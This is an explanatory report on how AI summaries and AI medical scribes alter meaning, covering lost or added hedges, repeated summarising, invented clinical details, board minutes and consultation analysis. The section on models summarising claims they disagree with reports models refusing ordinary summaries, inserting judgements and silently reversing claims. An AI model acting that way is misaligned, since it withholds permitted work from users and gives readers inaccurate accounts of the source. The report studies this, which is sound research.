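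Published writing shows signs of the same tendency. *SciZoom* (2026) compared machine-learning abstracts from before and after language models came into wide use, and found that words such as "may", "suggest" and "possibly" had become 22.8% less common. This is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of a text with its source, because authors may also have changed their habits for other reasons.

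### When a model weakens or corrects its source

Models can also make a firm statement weaker. In the study by Zahraei and colleagues, models summarised pairs of documents that differed only in whether the models agreed with the central claim, and were less faithful when they disagreed. The researchers sorted the outputs into eight kinds. Two counted as faithful: reporting the claim unchanged, and reporting it with a separate, explicit disclaimer. The six failures were:

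- weakening the claim, for example by changing "confirmed" to "claims"
- inserting a judgement such as "debunked"
- summarising the claim and then appending a correction
- treating the document as fiction, satire or a thought experiment
- refusing to summarise it
- reporting the opposite of the claim without any signal

Models from different developers failed in different ways. On safety-related documents that it disagreed with, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to summarise 46.6% and silently reversed only 1.3%, whereas silent reversal was the main failure of Tulu-3 70B after preference training. A refusal is inconvenient, but the reader knows to open the original. Asking the models to reason first often made their summaries less faithful. Claude Sonnet's faithfulness to documents it disagreed with fell from 66.7% to 10.3%, often because it treated the source as a parody or a thought experiment.

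Zahraei and colleagues link the problem to alignment training, the stage in which developers train a model to be helpful and avoid harm, and especially to a form of preference training called direct preference optimisation (DPO). They propose that a faithful summary of a harmful claim is often the rejected answer in a training pair, so the model learns to avoid such summaries more generally. In Tulu-3 70B, the gap in faithfulness between summaries of documents the model agreed with and summaries of those it disagreed with grew from 4.2 to 31.2 percentage points during this stage.

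Their other experiments support part of this explanation. When they rebuilt a model's training pairs so that the faithful summary was always the chosen one, the gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. Removing safety examples from the training data narrowed the overall gap only from 21.8 to 20.2 points, with a larger effect on safety topics. The scoring model behind Tulu's training also rated the faithful summary higher in 78.6% of safety-related pairs, so training did not simply reward misreporting. The choice of training pairs clearly matters, but the experiments do not establish that DPO itself caused the gap, since another method trained on the same data might have produced the same result.

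Under a plain instruction, seven models' summaries of 328 real social media posts containing health misinformation were unfaithful 37.2% to 45.7% of the time. The unfaithful summaries mostly weakened claims and almost never reversed them. Some of these cases are debatable, because the study's marking guide counts phrases such as "according to the document" as weakening, and a careful summariser might add those words to show whose claim it is. The weakening is clearer when a patient says "I took eight tablets" and the note reads "patient believes they took eight tablets", because the patient expressed no doubt.

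The same system can make hedged statements firmer and assertive ones milder. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, from very hedged to extremely assertive, and relayed each one 100 times. On an assertiveness scale from 0 to 10, the versions began between 2.4 and 7.2 and all ended near 4.4, so "I'm only guessing" and "I'm absolutely certain" may sound much the same by the time they reach the reader. This convergence may partly explain why Belem and colleagues found more increases than decreases, since they chose half of their radiology sentences for containing a hedge or similar marker.

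### Summaries of summaries

A remark may pass through several summaries before anyone acts on it. Software condenses the meeting, an assistant puts the result into a weekly update, and another program draws on the updates for a quarterly report. Suppose each pass keeps a qualifier such as "probably" with probability r, regardless of what happened in earlier passes. The chance that it survives k passes is r multiplied by itself k times, or r^k. If r is 0.9, the chance of surviving five passes is:

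0.9^5 ≈ 0.59

The manager's remark had a hedge and a condition. If each survives independently at this rate, the chance that both remain after five passes is 0.59 × 0.59, or about 35%.

Measured values of r vary widely. In the *EAIR* tests of business agents, only 9 of 146 first summaries kept the manager's hedge, which makes r about 0.06. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's news article, hedged phrases had a half-life of one step, so r was about 0.5. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) reports that 46% of the instructions in a long conversation with an AI system survived three rounds of summarising, so r was about 0.77.

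A later summary cannot reliably restore what an earlier one lost. If each text depends only on the one before it, none can contain more information about the original than its predecessor did, a result known in information theory as the data processing inequality. For example, two meetings could both lead to the line "contract will not be renewed", one with an exception for legal clearance and one without. Someone who has only that line cannot tell which meeting took place. A model might guess that there was an exception, but this would be inferred from general information about contracts, not from the meeting.

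At the end of each chain, Ghafouri and Ferrara asked the model to rewrite the final message of the news article for a human reader. The average number of surviving details rose from 8.7 to 8.8 out of 26.

Shortening a text unavoidably loses something. *ConCise* (2026), a paper on compressing the working notes of AI systems, therefore treats the main question as whether the loss accumulates from round to round. The r^k formula assumes that it accumulates at a constant rate.

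### Whether the drift settles

In several experiments, text that models repeatedly revised or paraphrased soon stopped changing. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise 50 scientific abstracts ten times each, with instructions to preserve every claim and number. At temperature 0, the first revision changed about 6% of the text and the last about 0.03%. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar result for paraphrasing, except that models tended to alternate between two versions.

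However, a text can stop changing after it has already lost some of its original meaning. Wu and colleagues measured how much each version differed from the one before, so a hedge lost in the first revision would not affect the later figures. They also had a Gemini model compare ten of the final abstracts with the originals, and it found the meaning intact in all ten. That is encouraging, but it may not hold for summaries, because the task was to polish a text and a summariser has to leave things out. In the news article that Ghafouri and Ferrara used, the number of surviving details also levelled off, but only after about two thirds had disappeared, mostly in the first 20 steps. Place names always survived, while hedges and quotations were among the first details to go.

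Errors kept accumulating in other experiments. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small open models translate or rephrase texts 100 times. One news story was originally about a lorry driver fined after his load destroyed a passing car. After 100 translations into Thai and back, it was about a small car that received compensation after a rock hit it. When the models rephrased texts in English, accuracy was still falling at the hundredth pass. At a temperature close to zero, translations through French lost a little accuracy in the first two rounds and then stabilised. These models are now old and had only seven to nine billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, so the size of the decline is weak evidence of how current systems would perform.

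More recent models still degrade documents, but more slowly. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) had 19 models make a complicated edit to a document and then undo it, ten times in a row. A perfect model would return the original each time. Gemini 3.1 Pro's documents scored 96.8% for similarity to the original after one round trip and 80.9% after ten. Claude Opus 4.6's went from 94.2% to 73.1%. Both scores fell less than they would have at a constant rate of loss, which would have left Gemini at about 72% (0.968^10) and Claude at 55%.

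Belem and colleagues found a similar pattern for certainty. Claude 4.5 Haiku had raised the certainty of 20% of radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. If each paraphrase had raised the certainty of a fifth of the remaining sentences, the figure after five would have been 67%. For scientific findings, most of the change came in the first paraphrase. A likely reason is that models preserve some wordings more easily than others, so the qualifiers most easily lost disappear early and the rest are more likely to survive. If so, the first summary would need the closest check, because it introduces much of the change and is nearest to the source.

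How much meaning survives also depends on the instruction and the kind of detail. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) describes a repeat of an experiment in which AI agents passed on a rumour. The meaning decayed faster without an instruction to be accurate, although a similar instruction backfired for Peters and Chin-Yee. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026), a model rephrased medical notes five times. The notes remained about as useful for predicting whether a patient would return to hospital, but became steadily less useful for assigning diagnosis codes, which depend on finer details.

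A length limit can also remove a detail that has survived many earlier rewrites. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) follows an AI agent's running summary of facts about its user, which the agent rewrote as new conversations came in. A line about the user's favourite skincare brand was 40% of the way through the summary after eight sessions and 93% after 30. The summary then exceeded its word limit and the software cut the excess from the end, so the line was gone by session 35.

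## Clinical notes written by AI scribes

Clinics offer some of the most detailed evidence on how well machine-written records preserve what people said and intended, because researchers can compare a note with a recording of the consultation. A note must make clear whether the doctor considered a test, ordered it or carried it out, because the next doctor needs to know.

### From consultation to signed note

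*Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Suki, a commercial AI scribe, drafts a note. Suki retrieves information about the patient and the visit from the clinic's electronic health record, transcribes the conversation, and then uses language models to turn both into a structured note that suits the doctor's specialty. The doctor should then read the draft, correct it and sign it. The signed note is the authoritative record of the visit, and later readers usually have no recording to compare it with.

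Other clinicians are the most frequent readers of these notes. In a statement published by Healthcare Innovation, the health researcher Richard Frankel called the electronic record "the de facto means of ensuring continuity of care". If a note lists a planned heart test as done, a colleague may see no need to order it, and the patient may wait for a result that never comes. In the United States, medical records also determine what a clinic can bill for, and courts may refer to them (Weiner, 2024). US law gives patients access to their charts as well, according to CRICO, which insures Harvard-affiliated hospitals against malpractice claims.

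### An audit of three commercial scribes

For *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, labelled A, B and C. Of the consultations, 57 were recordings of British doctors with actors as patients and 45 were simulated visits to American clinics. The researchers wrote the other 40, and in 30 of those they planted details that scribes tend to mishandle. They played audio to scribes B and C, and gave scribe A the transcripts. Scribe A produced two notes for each consultation, in different formats. They collected 565 notes in total, most of them in August 2026 and the rest that June.

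A language model, Claude Opus 5, searched every note 12 times. Eleven searches each looked for one known kind of error, such as a wrong dose or a missing fact, and the twelfth looked for any other kind. The searches produced 13,678 candidate errors, and the model rated 5,898 of them important enough to check.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then separately reviewed each remaining candidate against the full note and transcript. They were told to refute a candidate if they could defensibly do so, for example because the note's wording was a fair paraphrase or a justified clinical inference, or because the difference had no clinical importance. Both models upheld 423 candidates and both refuted 4,663. They disagreed on the other 812, and a third model, GPT-5.4, upheld 195 of those, for a total of 618 verified findings.

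These 618 findings came from 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%, 95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). The share of notes is more reliable than the number of findings, because two searches could find the same error. The researchers' main estimate is about 265 distinct errors.

The rate ranged from 21.3% of notes for Scribe A to 42.3% for Scribe C, but Fox and colleagues warn against ranking the products because the scribes did not all receive the consultations in the same way. The rate also varied with the material, from 13.5% of notes on one group of invented consultations to 43.4% on the British recordings, so a different mix of consultations would have changed the overall rate.

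### How far to trust the count

Two clinicians checked samples of the results without knowing which candidates the models had upheld. One, a doctor and an author of the study, agreed with 20 of 21 verified findings. The other, who had no part in the study, agreed with all 12 in a separate sample. This suggests few of the 618 findings are false alarms.

However, the researchers had mixed in 13 candidates that the models had rated important but refuted, and the clinicians judged all 13 to be genuine errors. They rejected only one of the 46 items they saw. Perhaps nearly all the candidates were real errors, in which case 31.3% is too low. Or clinicians may tend to agree when shown a possible error, in which case their approval of 32 of the 33 verified findings is weaker evidence than it seems.

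The scribes' lack of access to patient records probably raised the rate, since in many clinics a record would have supplied the patient's name and sex. Excluding findings about invented identities lowers the rate to 27.3%, and also excluding invented dates lowers it to 24.8%. But real consultations are longer and messier than recordings with actors, and the audit included no live ones. It also had no doctors' notes on the same consultations, so it cannot show whether the scribes did better or worse than doctors.

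Fox and colleagues work at Composo, a company that builds tools for evaluating AI, so they have a commercial interest in the subject. They published their prompts and all 618 findings with the supporting transcript passages, but not the notes, because the vendors' terms restrict republication.

### Plans, options and retractions

Many of the verified errors misstated what the doctor had decided or done. In one consultation, the doctor was arranging an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, for when reception had a free slot. Scribe C's note recorded the ECG as performed in the clinic that day. The audit found 32 cases in which a planned test read as completed, across 11 consultations and all three products.

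In another consultation, the doctor discussed a choice between two antibiotics, and Scribe C's note listed both as prescriptions. Fourteen findings were of this kind, with an option recorded as an order. A model graded 44 of the 46 findings in these two groups as critical, meaning they could plausibly change the patient's care or safety. The notes named the right test and the right drugs, so a check of names alone would have missed the errors.

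In the clearest failure to follow a speaker's change of mind, a doctor proposed a thumb spica, a splint that holds the thumb still, and then said, "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". Scribe A's note reads "Thumb spica applied", and Scribe B made the same mistake. Both scribes recorded a withdrawn proposal as the final decision. Fox and colleagues could not fit this error into the categories of earlier audits, since the doctor did mention the splint and the scribes had not invented it. All 11 findings of this kind come from that single consultation, so they show that the error happens but can't be used to estimate how often.

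The scribes also filled in details that nobody had said or that the recording had not captured. When a patient's name was inaudible, one note used "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. Another called a patient who gave his name as John Smith "a 32-year-old woman". The 93 findings about invented names or sexes came from 34 consultations.

A patient record would prevent most of those mistakes, but the same tendency can affect facts the doctor asks about for the first time. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, but Scribe B's note recorded an aspirin allergy. Doctors give aspirin for suspected heart attacks, so a falsely recorded allergy could lead them to withhold it. If the note had marked the answer as unclear, the doctor could have asked again. The audit gives no rate for this behaviour because Fox and colleagues did not count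 how often the scribes left an unknown blank.

Two of the scribes documented physical examinations in telephone consultations. In one consultation, the doctor said aloud that they would normally examine the patient but could not, but the note still included an examination section describing the patient's rash. In another, a doctor asked whether a previous doctor had discussed the risks of aspirin, and the note recorded that the patient received that advice during the current visit.

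The audit probably undercounts errors about plans. The search for plans or possibilities that a note presented as done or definite produced 552 candidates, and the reviewing models upheld only 25 (4.5%), the lowest share for any search. Other searches found the rest of the 46 findings about tests and prescriptions. The models upheld 32.2% of the candidates about wrong doses or measurements. A dose can be checked directly against the transcript, but when a note makes a plan sound firmer than it was, a reviewer told to refute the error can often argue that something the doctor said justified the wording.

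### The effect of the review instruction

Fox and colleagues tested how much their strict instruction had shaped the result. They had Claude Opus 5 review the 1,295 candidate errors from 115 of the notes again, with the same evidence and settings. This time they told it to uphold any candidate that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable.

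| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with at least one upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 alone | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 alone | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with GPT-5.4 settling splits | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 alone | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The more lenient instruction raised the share of candidates that Claude Opus 5 upheld from 9.3% to 79.0%. The lenient review upheld every candidate that the full panel of models had upheld, plus 889 more. The effect was greatest for text under the wrong heading, where the panel upheld 4.3% of candidates and the lenient reviewer upheld 88.5%, presumably because misplaced text is worth moving but rarely makes a note false.

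The error rate also depended on the choice of model. Under the same strict instruction, GPT-5.5 found errors in more than half of the notes, about twice as many as Claude Opus 5 did. The paper's title might have given that higher figure if the researchers had used GPT-5.5 alone.

The strict and lenient instructions measure different things, so neither gives the true error rate. The strict one estimates how many notes contain an error that is hard to explain away, and the lenient one estimates how many notes a careful colleague would want to change. The two clinicians accepted all 13 refuted candidates, so they seem to have been closer to the lenient standard.

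### Why published audits disagree

This experiment helps explain why the results of earlier audits of scribes differed so much, particularly on omissions. Fox and colleagues cite three studies in which omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors, compared with 23.1% in their own audit.

The panel of reviewing models upheld 6.1% of the candidates from the search for missing facts, compared with 24.6% of those from the search for invented ones. Another model pass re-examined 40 omissions that the panel had rejected and found that it had rejected 10 of them because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. A human auditor who expects a diagnosis in the assessment section might well count it as missing if only the history mentions it.

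The review standard can't explain the whole difference. Under the four standards in the table, omissions made up between 22.3% and 33.9% of the upheld errors, well below the 54% to 86% in the earlier studies. Part of the difference must come from how auditors look for errors, since someone who reads mainly for omissions will find more of them. The scribes also differ. One of the earlier studies applied the same standard to two scribes, and omissions were 54% of the errors for one and 83% for the other.

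Audits also count different units, such as errors, sentences or whole notes. When Fox and colleagues counted whole notes, they found at least one omission in 15.4% of them, close to the 18% in the one study they cite that counted the same way.

### Doctors' ratings of their own drafts

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis. In July and August 2024, 31 doctors used a scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts. They reported omissions in 18% of the rated drafts, invented content in 11.5%, and statements the scribe had misreported or attributed to the wrong person in 9.3%. Overall, 32% of the drafts had at least one problem. In 5.3%, a doctor judged that an error could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it.

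In several of the doctors' examples, the draft misstated what the doctor wanted the patient to do. One draft told a patient to take a medicine "for one month" when the doctor had made continuing it conditional. Another said to have blood drawn in one week, when the doctor meant one week before the next appointment. A third told the patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not part of the doctor's plan.

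The doctors had been in the room and knew what they had meant, which an auditor with a transcript can only infer. But they checked the drafts from memory, typically about four hours after the visit, and could have missed anything they had forgotten. They were also volunteers, and most rated fewer than the 20 notes the hospital had asked for. Among 960 notes for which the vendor supplied editing data, doctors changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unedited. These figures do not show how many errors got through, because an unedited note may have needed no changes.

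### Ontario's approved scribes

Vendors of AI scribes can win government approval even when their test notes contain errors. Supply Ontario, the Canadian province's procurement agency, gave competing vendors the same two simulated recordings and asked clinical experts to assess their notes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reviewed the experts' comments on the 20 vendors that won approval. All 20 had produced inaccurate notes. Nine vendors' notes contained fabricated material, including referrals for therapy and blood tests that nobody in the recordings had mentioned. Twelve vendors' notes named a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed, and 17 vendors' notes missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests.

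These figures count vendors, so they do not mean that 60% of notes in Ontario name the wrong drug. Each vendor was tested on two recordings and so had only two chances to fail. The vendors produced the notes on their own premises, without evaluators watching, and could have run the recordings several times and submitted the best result. They signed statements that they had not edited the notes.

Accuracy made up 4% of the score used to approve vendors, while having a presence in Ontario made up 30%. There was no minimum score for accuracy, so a vendor could in principle have scored zero on it and still been approved. The province's guidelines told doctors to review each note, but the software did not have to make them confirm that they had. The auditor recommended adding a confirmation step.

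According to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*, the minister responsible, Stephen Crawford, replied that the errors arose in testing, not in use with patients. That is true of the errors in the notes the experts read, but the test was meant to predict how the products would perform with patients, and the agency approved products that had made these errors.

In Britain, too, the regulator's reasoning depends on a clinician reviewing the summary. Guidance from July 2026, cited by Fox and colleagues, does not class a scribe as a medical device if it summarises a consultation for a clinician to review.

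### Scribes and human note-takers on the same visits

Two studies compared AI notes with human notes on the same consultations, and reached different conclusions about how large the gap is.

The less favourable study comes from the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals and clinics for former members of the US armed forces. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes how Ashok Reddy and colleagues recorded five simulated primary care visits and obtained notes from 11 AI scribes and 18 human clinicians. Thirty raters, who did not know which notes were human, scored them on ten aspects of quality. The human notes scored higher in all five cases. For a visit about back pain, the human notes averaged 43.8 points out of 50 and the AI notes 20.3, according to Federal Practitioner. The gap was wider in visits with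 background noise or face masks.

The scores cover qualities such as organisation and brevity as well as accuracy, so a low score does not necessarily mean that a note misreported the visit. The scale can also be unreliable. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which two ratings of the same emergency department notes had a correlation of only 0.07. Averaging several raters' scores reduces this problem, and a difference of 23.5 points is too large to dismiss as noise. But the Veterans researchers tested drafts that no clinician had corrected, and the humans did not have to write their notes during a busy clinic. The researchers' contracts also prevented them from reporting results for individual vendors.

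Palm and colleagues found a much smaller gap in the other study for Suki's developer. For each of 97 real visits recorded in October 2024, the company's scribe and a specialist doctor each wrote a note from the same audio and transcript. The doctors' notes scored an average of 4.25 out of 5 and the AI notes 4.20. Reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the doctors' notes. They rated the AI notes as more thorough but less concise, and preferred them overall in 47% of comparisons, against 39% for the doctors' notes.

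Several things could explain the difference between the two studies. Palm and colleagues tested one product, chosen by the company that makes it, and excluded recordings with very poor sound. They also had only one doctor per specialty write the human notes, so a weak or strong writer could have shifted the results. Even the vendor's own study found more invented content in the AI notes, though readers preferred them.

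The 20% for doctors is surprising, because these doctors had a recording and no patient waiting. The reviewers' standard for what counts as a hallucination may explain some of it, but that standard would have raised the AI figure too, so the gap of 11 percentage points is more informative than either rate alone.

### How accurate doctors' own notes are

Notes that doctors write from memory in an ordinary clinic are a low standard of comparison for AI scribes. In *How accurate is the medical record?*, by Weiner, Wang and colleagues, actors posing as patients secretly recorded their visits to 36 doctors. The researchers compared 105 of the resulting notes with the recordings and found 636 errors. Of these, 181 were findings that had not occurred during the visit, and 455 were omissions of findings that had. Ninety percent of the notes had at least one error.

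Some of these errors favoured the clinic financially. Forty of the notes supported billing at level 4, a higher rate of payment, but the recordings justified that level for only 23 visits. Because the insurer pays for what the doctor wrote, the note is plainly the authoritative record for billing.

Human notes also describe examinations that did not happen. For *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019), observers followed nine trainee emergency doctors through 180 patient visits. The doctors thought the study was about how they spent their time. The observers confirmed 53.2% of the notes' claims that a doctor had examined a part of the body, such as the heart or the abdomen, counting only examinations that an observer could have seen. For questions about symptoms, recordings confirmed only 38.5% of the notes'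 claims, partly because many doctors used a stock phrase saying that all other symptoms were absent.

The unsupported examinations were mostly those less relevant to the patient's complaint. Among patients with abdominal or urinary complaints, observers could not confirm 3 of 55 documented examinations of that region, compared with 27 of 33 of the ears, nose and throat. Berdahl and colleagues suggest that the causes include software that fills in standard text automatically and US payment rules that since 1995 have tied a doctor's fee to what the note contains. Human scribes made little difference, with observers confirming 53.6% of documented examinations in visits with a scribe and 52.8% in visits without one.

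An AI scribe that describes a physical examination during a telephone call repeats an old fault of medical records, recording findings that nobody checked, but in a less predictable form. A doctor who reads "ears normal" in the notes of a patient with stomach pain may recognise stock text and ignore it, but an invented description of a particular rash is harder to spot because it looks like something that somebody saw.

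Doctors' notes also neglect what patients bring up themselves. In the study of 49 veterans' clinic visits, Weiner found that 92% of notes fully covered the psychological and social matters the clinician had raised, but only 45% fully covered those the patient had raised. An AI scribe could improve on this because it does not depend on the doctor having thought a remark worth remembering. The missed mental health details in Ontario suggest that scribes do not yet record such remarks reliably.

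The error rates from the concealed recordings (90% of doctors' notes) and the audit of AI scribes (31.3% of notes) are not comparable, because the two studies used different standards. Under the lenient instruction, the audit found errors in 96.5% of notes. The paired studies are better evidence, and both favour the human notes on accuracy, though the people who wrote those notes were working under better conditions than most doctors do. It remains unclear whether a scribe's draft is more faithful than the note a tired doctor would write at the end of the day.

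The most important comparison for patients is between signed notes that began as AI drafts and signed notes that doctors wrote unaided. Taylor Anderson, who led an earlier audit of five scribes, told Federal Practitioner there was no current research on the edited notes that go into patients' charts.

### What clinicians gain

Clinics adopt scribes mainly to reduce paperwork, and there is good evidence that scribes make the work feel easier for doctors. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a 2026 review, identifies two randomised trials as the best evidence on scribes. In one, Lukac and colleagues assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties to use one of two scribes, DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to work as usual. Doctors with either scribe reported a significantly lower task load, by 39.9 points for DAX Copilot and 31.7 for Nabla on the Physician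 Task Load questionnaire. They also reported less exhaustion from work. The doctors knew whether they had a scribe, which may have influenced their answers, and the trial measured errors through surveys instead of auditing the notes.

The evidence on burnout is weaker. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, a study of 263 clinicians in six US health systems, the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. The study had no randomized control group, so some of the fall may have had other causes. According to the 2026 review, the effect on burnout could vary by setting and be absent in some.

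Time savings are also uncertain. The review's pooled estimate was a saving of 0.24 standard deviations in documentation time, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a saving of 1.10 to an increase of 0.61. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* reports a simulation in which primary care clinicians spent 36.3% of each visit on documentation when they wrote the note themselves and 11.2% when they used a scribe. However, the visits were not significantly shorter once the researchers included the time clinicians spent reviewing and editing the drafts.

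## Minutes and rules that speak for a group

A patient who reads a consultation note can usually tell whether it matches what they meant. No single member of a board or council can settle that question for the group, so the members have to agree on an account of what they decided. Most organisations do this by approving minutes.

### How minutes become the record

A secretary takes notes during the meeting and circulates a draft, and the people who attended send corrections. At the next meeting the chair asks whether the minutes are accurate, the members approve them with any changes, and the chair signs them. This turns the draft from one person's account into the authoritative record, which for a British company also counts as evidence of what the directors did.

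When members approve minutes, they confirm only that the record is accurate. A director who has changed her mind about a contract can't properly reverse the decision by amending the minutes, and has to propose a new decision. In practice, it is easy to confuse correcting the minutes with changing the decision, because members approve them from memory, often weeks later, and someone who sincerely remembers the discussion as more favorable to their own view may ask for a "correction".

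Minutes deliberately omit most of the discussion. According to Canadian legal advice on Mondaq, a website that republishes law firms' articles, minutes exist to show the board's process, and the corporate secretary is responsible for the official record even when an AI tool has taken notes. The advice recommends keeping separate minutes for confidential sessions and having members approve them at the next confidential session.

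### Why a group's intent is hard to summarise

Members can agree on words and mean different things by them. Suppose a committee resolves to "review the supplier in the new year". One member expects a meeting in January about ending the contract, and another expects a routine look before the summer. They may have chosen vague wording because a more precise version would have lost the vote. If a note-taking program changes the phrase to "the committee will decide in January whether to drop the supplier", the minutes settle a disagreement that the members left open.

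People who stay silent about a proposal may agree with it, but they may also have missed it, deferred to the chair or assumed somebody else would object. A chair can remove the doubt by saying "if nobody objects, that's agreed". The same doubt arises when the minutes come up for approval, because a chair who hears no corrections usually treats them as approved.

Even a clear vote may have no shared reason behind it. Suppose three directors agree that they should buy a warehouse only if the price is fair and the roof is sound.

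| Director | Is the price fair? | Is the roof sound? | Buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Most directors think the price is fair, most think the roof is sound, and most vote against buying the warehouse. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. "The board found the price fair and the roof sound" would be correct on both points, but a reader would conclude that the board wanted the warehouse. "The board declined because of the roof" would be wrong, because only Ben thought the roof was unsound. An accurate summary has to give the vote and each director's views, but models tend to lose that detail when they merge dissent into consensus.

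### What AI note-takers change

Many AI note-takers produce a list of tasks, with a name beside each, as soon as a call ends. In its November 2026 briefing, Clifford Chance advises companies not to rely on these lists until someone has verified them. Everyone can receive the list almost immediately, but the minutes aren't approved until the next meeting. If a board meets monthly, people may finish all the tasks before anyone has approved a record of what the board asked for.

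The software also has to work out who is speaking, which is harder when several people share a microphone. A wrong name can do more damage in a meeting than in a clinic because what a remark means depends on the speaker's authority. "We'll stop hiring" may be a decision if the chief executive says it and a guess if a junior analyst does. Clifford Chance tells reviewers to look for misattributed remarks, lost context, omissions and inaccuracies.

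White & Case warns that when the transcript and the minutes differ, a regulator or an opponent in a dispute may prefer whichever is more detailed. That will often be the transcript, which includes side comments and unfinished thoughts that a secretary would have left out. The firm advises companies to label AI drafts as unreviewed and to record which version is official. These steps should help colleagues choose the right document, but they may not stop a court from considering the others.

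Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026), which reports a survey of governance professionals from March and April, describes boards' adoption of AI as early-stage and inconsistent.

There is also little evidence on accuracy. Neither law firm gives an error rate for AI minutes, and the nearest figures come from research on summaries in general, such as the tests by Min and colleagues. Those results are a good reason to check a draft, but they don't measure how often AI-drafted board minutes misstate a decision.

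### Whether to keep the transcript

Clifford Chance and the Canadian advice on Mondaq both recommend destroying AI notes once they are no longer needed to prepare the minutes. Clifford Chance sees a risk that someone will otherwise treat a transcript as a record the company must keep for as long as the minutes. Transcripts also contain personal data, which employees can ask to see and the company shouldn't hold for longer than it needs.

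Deletion may also protect frank discussion. White & Case warns that directors who know they are being recorded may speak less openly. That is plausible, since boards need to discuss bad ideas before rejecting them, but the firm does not measure the effect. Deleting the recording a month later would only partly help, because a lawsuit in the meantime would oblige the company to keep it.

The minutes are also the only text that the group has endorsed as an account of what it decided, although a transcript is a better guide to what each person said. Someone who quotes a director's remark from ten minutes into a meeting may misrepresent a decision that the board reached forty minutes later.

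Once the recording and transcript are deleted, nobody can check the minutes against them. This matters most to people with little influence over the draft, such as an outvoted director whose objection was left out. A federal appeals court in Washington ordered FBI agents to keep their interview notes for much the same reason. Having members approve the minutes is a weak substitute if they see only the draft. Clifford Chance advises companies to disable automatic sharing of recordings and transcripts, so most directors may have to check the minutes from memory.

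A transcript is most useful in the weeks before the minutes are approved, while people still remember the meeting and can correct the draft. A company could let members check disputed passages during that time and delete the transcript afterwards. It would still have one formal record and would probably catch many of the errors that matter, but it would have no remedy for an error noticed a year later. Clifford Chance makes exceptions for litigation, investigations and freedom of information requests, but these protect only material that still exists when the dispute or request arises.

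Public bodies have a stronger reason to keep the originals. Most people bound by a council's decision were not at the meeting, and they have no vote on whether its minutes are accurate.

### Turning replies into themes

In a public consultation, a government asks anyone interested to comment on a proposal. The people who reply never meet or vote, and ministers usually learn their views from a list of themes with a count beside each. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports that the UK government runs around 600 consultations a year and that some attract more than 100,000 responses.

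Makinson and colleagues work at the Incubator for AI, a government team that built a tool called Consult to speed up the analysis. Consult first groups all the replies to a question and drafts a list of themes. Officials edit and approve the list. A language model then assigns each reply one or more of the approved themes.

The team's first test on a live consultation concerned Scottish plans to regulate non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Four officials worked on the themes. Six reviewers then divided up the replies, checked the themes Consult had assigned to each and changed any they thought wrong. They left the themes unchanged for 60% of the replies.

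To give credit for partly correct answers, the team calculated an F1 score. This combines precision (the share of Consult's themes that the reviewer accepted) and recall (the share of the reviewer's themes that Consult had found). If Consult assigned themes A and B and the reviewer wanted A, B and C, precision is 1 and recall is 2/3:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 1 × 2/3 ÷ (1 + 2/3) = 0.8

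The average across replies was 0.76. Makinson and colleagues argue that the differences hardly affected the ranking of themes, which they regard as the main influence on policy. Most themes moved by about one place or less, though in five of the six questions one theme moved further, by up to five places. On the question they use as an illustration, the top three themes were the same but the first two swapped places, so a minister who asked for the most common concern would have received a different answer. Consult counted 318 replies for one of these two themes and 277 for the other, while the reviewers counted 250 and 329.

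A much larger test followed, using a consultation on proposals to reform disability benefits. For the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people reviewed the themes Consult had assigned to 87,738 replies to 17 questions. They left 73% of its assignments unchanged, and the average F1 score was 0.816. When two reviewers independently checked the same replies, they gave identical themes in only 65% of cases, and their F1 score against each other was 0.710. The Incubator concludes that Consult was at least as good as a human process.

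That comparison favours the tool, because both reviewers started from Consult's answers. Suppose two reviewers each change 27% of the replies, independently and in different ways. Each will match Consult on 73% of replies, but they will match each other only where both left the answer alone:

0.73 × 0.73 ≈ 0.53

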